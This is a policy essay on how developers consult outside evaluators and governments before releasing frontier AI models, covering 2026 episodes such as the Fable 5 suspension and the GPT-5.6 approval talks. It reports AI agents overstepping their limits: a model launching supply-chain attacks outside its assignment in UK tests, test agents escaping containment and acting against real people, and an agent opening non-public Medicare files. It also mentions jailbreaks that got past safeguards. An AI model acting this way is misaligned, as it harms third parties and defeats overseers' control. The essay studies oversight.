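Suppose OpenAI wants to give its staff a new model on 20 December. Transluce would be in the first weeks of its pilot, and Apollo would have about three months left. If either found a serious problem, it could tell OpenAI at once, and Transluce could go straight to the board committee. But OpenAI wouldn't have to ask whether they had found anything, wait for an answer or explain why it went ahead.

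Goodfire may have the most direct influence on training, because OpenAI's researchers are supposed to use its findings to fix problems as they arise. Goodfire's work also looks the least like an independent review. Apollo and Transluce are better placed to criticise OpenAI publicly, but their reports may come out after the decisions they concern.

METR has a better chance of giving Anthropic timely advice, because evaluators with an office in the company and access to its internal systems may learn of a decision in time to object before it is final. Anthropic says embedded evaluators should be able to follow such decisions, but it has not promised to delay any of them until METR has responded. The July version of its safety policy, written before METR moved in, still says only that Anthropic "usually" seeks outside feedback on Risk Reports.

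OpenAI could add a duty to consult with few new procedures, since it is already working on rules for safety cases and will let Transluce review some of the documents. It could promise to send each safety case for a training run to an evaluator twenty working days before the run continues, and to answer the evaluator's comments in writing. It could do the same before a model moves from research to everyday use by staff.

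By early December, none of the evaluators appeared to have published a report under the new agreements. If Transluce keeps to its schedule, its six weeks at OpenAI will end in mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months will run until about mid-March.

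## Whether governments should be among those consulted

There is no published case of a private evaluator delaying a release, but in June 2026 US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launch, then persuaded OpenAI to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. Developers can't easily ignore advisers with that much power, which makes governments both more useful and more dangerous than other outsiders. Developers promise governments little in their safety policies, and Google writes only that it "may engage" them.

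### What officials can add

A developer can measure how well its model finds flaws in software, but it usually can't find out which power companies a foreign intelligence service has already broken into, or what that service still needs help with. Government officials may know both. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

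Keeping tests secret also helps keep their answers out of models' training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which may include published test questions, so a model can score well because it was trained on the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre and withheld from developers for this reason. Scale tested about 30 models, which mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous.

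Elected governments also have a better claim than any evaluator to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for a model's benefits. That claim is weaker when officials decide in secret, and it doesn't extend to people in other countries, who can't vote them out.

Above all, governments can protect people. An evaluator who discovers that a new model can break into hospital networks can warn the developer, while a government can warn the hospitals and help them repair their systems. Under Trump's order, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can choose those partners together with officials, which could give operators of critical infrastructure a head start on attackers. To help in this way, the government needs early notice and a chance to try the model, but not the power to stop the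 release.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testers lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He has a good point about clearances, but his claim about capacity is more doubtful. The US testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. METR, a private tester, raised commitments worth seven times the US centre's annual budget in six months. The NSA surely has far more money, but it also has many other responsibilities.

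### The agreements with the testing institutes

The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the centre's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

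On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who had defeated those safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. One stated aim is to drive "voluntary product improvements". The announcement does not cover what CAISI may publish or whether a developer must wait for its findings.

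Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the institute (AISI) has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since November 2023. A December 2025 memorandum extended the partnership to joint research, with shared access to models and data and joint publications. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI and the US centre announced partnerships with Microsoft on the same day.

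| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Publication | Had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems' safety by August 2026 | Regularly publishes findings on named models |
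| Power to delay a release | None announced | None announced |
| No announced agreement | Meta | Meta, xAI |

Meta let METR examine its internal models early in 2026, so it doesn't refuse all outsiders. Even the companies with agreements could release a model before the institute had finished testing it.

### What government testers have found

When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, it found continued improvement on exercises that test single hacking skills and significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. Officials need to know this because restricting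 one company's model achieves little if a rival's can do the same, and a single developer's tests would not have established it. Anthropic held Mythos back from wide release, but it was already worried about the model's hacking abilities, and nothing published suggests that AISI's results determined that decision.

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra gave a less favourable picture than OpenAI's own account. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. AISI tested a pre-release version in simulated environments, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that Astra launched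 supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Such attacks reach a victim through software that the victim trusts.

Both results can be true, because a model may behave better on ordinary coding and worse when its task is hacking. But someone who read only the system card would have thought that Astra was more obedient than Sol in general. AISI published its findings on 28 September, and AFP had reported on 3 September that OpenAI was beginning to release the model. OpenAI may have heard the findings privately before then. If so, neither OpenAI nor AISI has explained what OpenAI changed in response.

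Some government testing needs no agreement, because anyone can download an open-weight model. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly tested the public versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that, in less than 12 hours for each, they got past the safeguards and obtained information that could be used in an attack. GAO conceded that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. Its report became public on 18 November, too late to inform the release of any of the models tested.

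Developers invite governments to look at systems they use internally. AISI has red-teamed the software that frontier companies use to monitor their own models, much as METR did at Anthropic.

### Political control and security at the institutes

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials at the US centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials made the claim anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could have the centre's findings changed or suppressed to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

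The centre was already unstable. According to América TeVé, it hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. Consulting a body like this may still produce useful technical advice, but the public can't tell whether developers receive the advice the testers wanted to give.

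Government testers can cause harm themselves. AISI couldn't fully contain the agents it was testing in a routine cyber evaluation, and they took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this, later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in the incident, and has since tightened the security of its tests. A developer that hands over a model with its safeguards removed trusts the tester's computer security as well as its discretion.

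Officials may also learn things that have little to do with safety. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6, it gave the government the names of prospective customers. Trump's order calls for rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. Such rules protect better against theft than against officials using what they learn in other negotiations with the company.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US military

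In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

The dispute was over how the government, as a customer, could use Anthropic's models. It shows that this administration will use security powers against a developer that rejects its terms as a buyer. It doesn't show that officials abuse consultation, because Anthropic had not asked for the government's advice about a release. Still, a company that expects a government review soon has reason to be more accommodating in contract talks, even if nobody mentions the review.

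The conflict can also make a reviewer too lenient. A defence ministry that wants a model quickly may not want another part of the government to find fault with it. Ownership would make this worse, because a government with a stake in a developer would profit from the releases it was reviewing. In July 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake, though Altman said there were "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

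Separating the government's role as tester from its role as buyer would help. A testing institute with its own budget and a duty to publish would be harder for a military buyer to influence than a group of officials who answer to the White House.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defenders. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch.

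Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for everyone, and Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

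Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, worried more broadly that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might use the models. By Anthropic's account, his letter gave no specific details.

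The intervention led Anthropic to train a new filter with the government, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic could presumably have trained the same filter while the model stayed available. Anthropic also says the US centre tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts gave little support to the alarm.

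Consulting the government beforehand did not protect Anthropic from any of this. Officials had months of contact with the company, apparently raised no objection before the launch, and then acted within days on one report. They relied on a previously unused Commerce Department power under a 2018 export control law. Export control experts questioned whether it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations don't control remote access.

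Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It also said it "will" give government partners access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. This promise is firmer than anything in its safety policy on outside input before a release. However, Anthropic judges which models qualify, and it did not promise to wait for the results or answer them. The promise doesn't mention internal use.

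Breaking the commitment could still hurt Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Another 18 days without its best models would probably hurt the company far more than the $1 million fine available under California's SB 53.

### GPT-5.6 and approval without rules

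Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. This was the first time that US officials had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz reported that there were 20 initial partners and that, according to a memo from Altman, the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI described the process more mildly, telling Fortune (2026) that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

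The US centre tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Yet about a week earlier Lutnick had said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

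Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials. This is the clearest statement by a developer that consulting a government changed something around a release, but he didn't say what the changes were. They may have fixed serious faults or only eased an official's worries. He called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

OpenAI had in effect needed approval, without any published rule on what officials would test, how long they could take, or how to appeal. Formal licensing would at least have required rules on those points. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much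 of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. It was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A smaller developer can't prepare for a threshold it has never seen, and outsiders can't check whether a company consulted the government when it should have.

Policy made this way can also change suddenly. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that in late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign a nearly identical order, then abruptly postponed the signing.

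### Other governments, and the Australian Medicare files

The order against Anthropic cut off users in every other country, whose governments had no say in it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the power to do this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. British officials who had helped test Fable would presumably have counted as foreign nationals too.

If several governments could each veto a release, mistaken refusals would add up. Suppose five governments each wrongly refuse one sound release in twenty, and decide independently. At least one would then block about 23% of sound releases. Advice doesn't have this problem, because a developer can weigh conflicting recommendations and still decide whether to release.

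For most governments, the pressing need is to hear about harm that has already reached them. One of OpenAI's agents opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI delayed telling Australia. A promise to consult the company's home government would not have helped Australians. A review before release might not have helped either, since agents can cause such incidents during internal tests.

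A duty to notify would have addressed the delay directly. A developer could promise to tell the affected government within three days of discovering that its agent had entered a non-public system, even if it didn't yet know what the agent had read. Officials could then secure the files and warn the people concerned. The company wouldn't have to reveal secrets about its model or give up control over its releases, so most objections to involving governments hardly apply. But the deadline would start only at discovery, so it would do little for a victim if nobody was watching the agents. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

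Existing promises to notify governments mostly benefit the US government. Anthropic's list of commitments to it includes telling "appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, which might help a warning reach more governments, but an agreement between institutes does not oblige companies to notify anyone.

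### Notification, consultation and approval

| Objection | Duty to notify | Duty to consult | Duty to obtain approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Slight | Real, because officials can threaten to use other powers | Greatest, because officials can simply refuse |
| Leaks | Limited to what the notice contains | Greater, because testers need the model | As great as for consultation |
| Delay | Almost none | As long as the notice period | Unlimited unless the law sets a deadline |
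| Conflicting demands | None | The developer chooses between them | One refusal blocks the release |
| Government as customer | Slight | Can bias the advice | Can bias the decision |
| Officials' warnings go unheeded | Applies fully | Applies, but the developer can be made to answer | Doesn't apply |

Consulting a government is formally distinct from obtaining its approval, but the distinction was less clear in practice in June 2026. OpenAI received a request, knowing that the same administration had just shut down a rival's models. When a government has such powers, a company may treat its advice as an order. Publishing the advice and the company's reply would make this easier to detect, though some advice will have to stay secret because it reveals what officials know about an attacker.

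Approval is hardest to defend where officials can refuse without giving reasons. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November by Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would limit that power. Developers would give the NSA access to covered models before the first release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

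That default sensibly protects against an understaffed or obstructive agency, but it also means a dangerous model could be released because the reviewers were busy. Sixty days is about 43 working days. On the earlier invented figures, a review worth a net 8 to society would still be worth 3.7 after that wait if each working day of delay subtracted 0.1, but it would be a serious mistake if each day subtracted 1. The bill would therefore need an exception for urgent security fixes that count as substantial modifications. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill covers deployment, so a model used only inside the company may escape review.

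The Trump administration officially opposes compulsory approval and prefers voluntary cooperation with the industry. In the June order, the president wrote that his government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and he ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new AI models. Lutnick's order against Anthropic came ten days later. Supporters of a statute can cite the two orders together, because the government shut off a model even without a licensing system, and the developer had none of the deadlines or stated reasons that a licensing law could have required.
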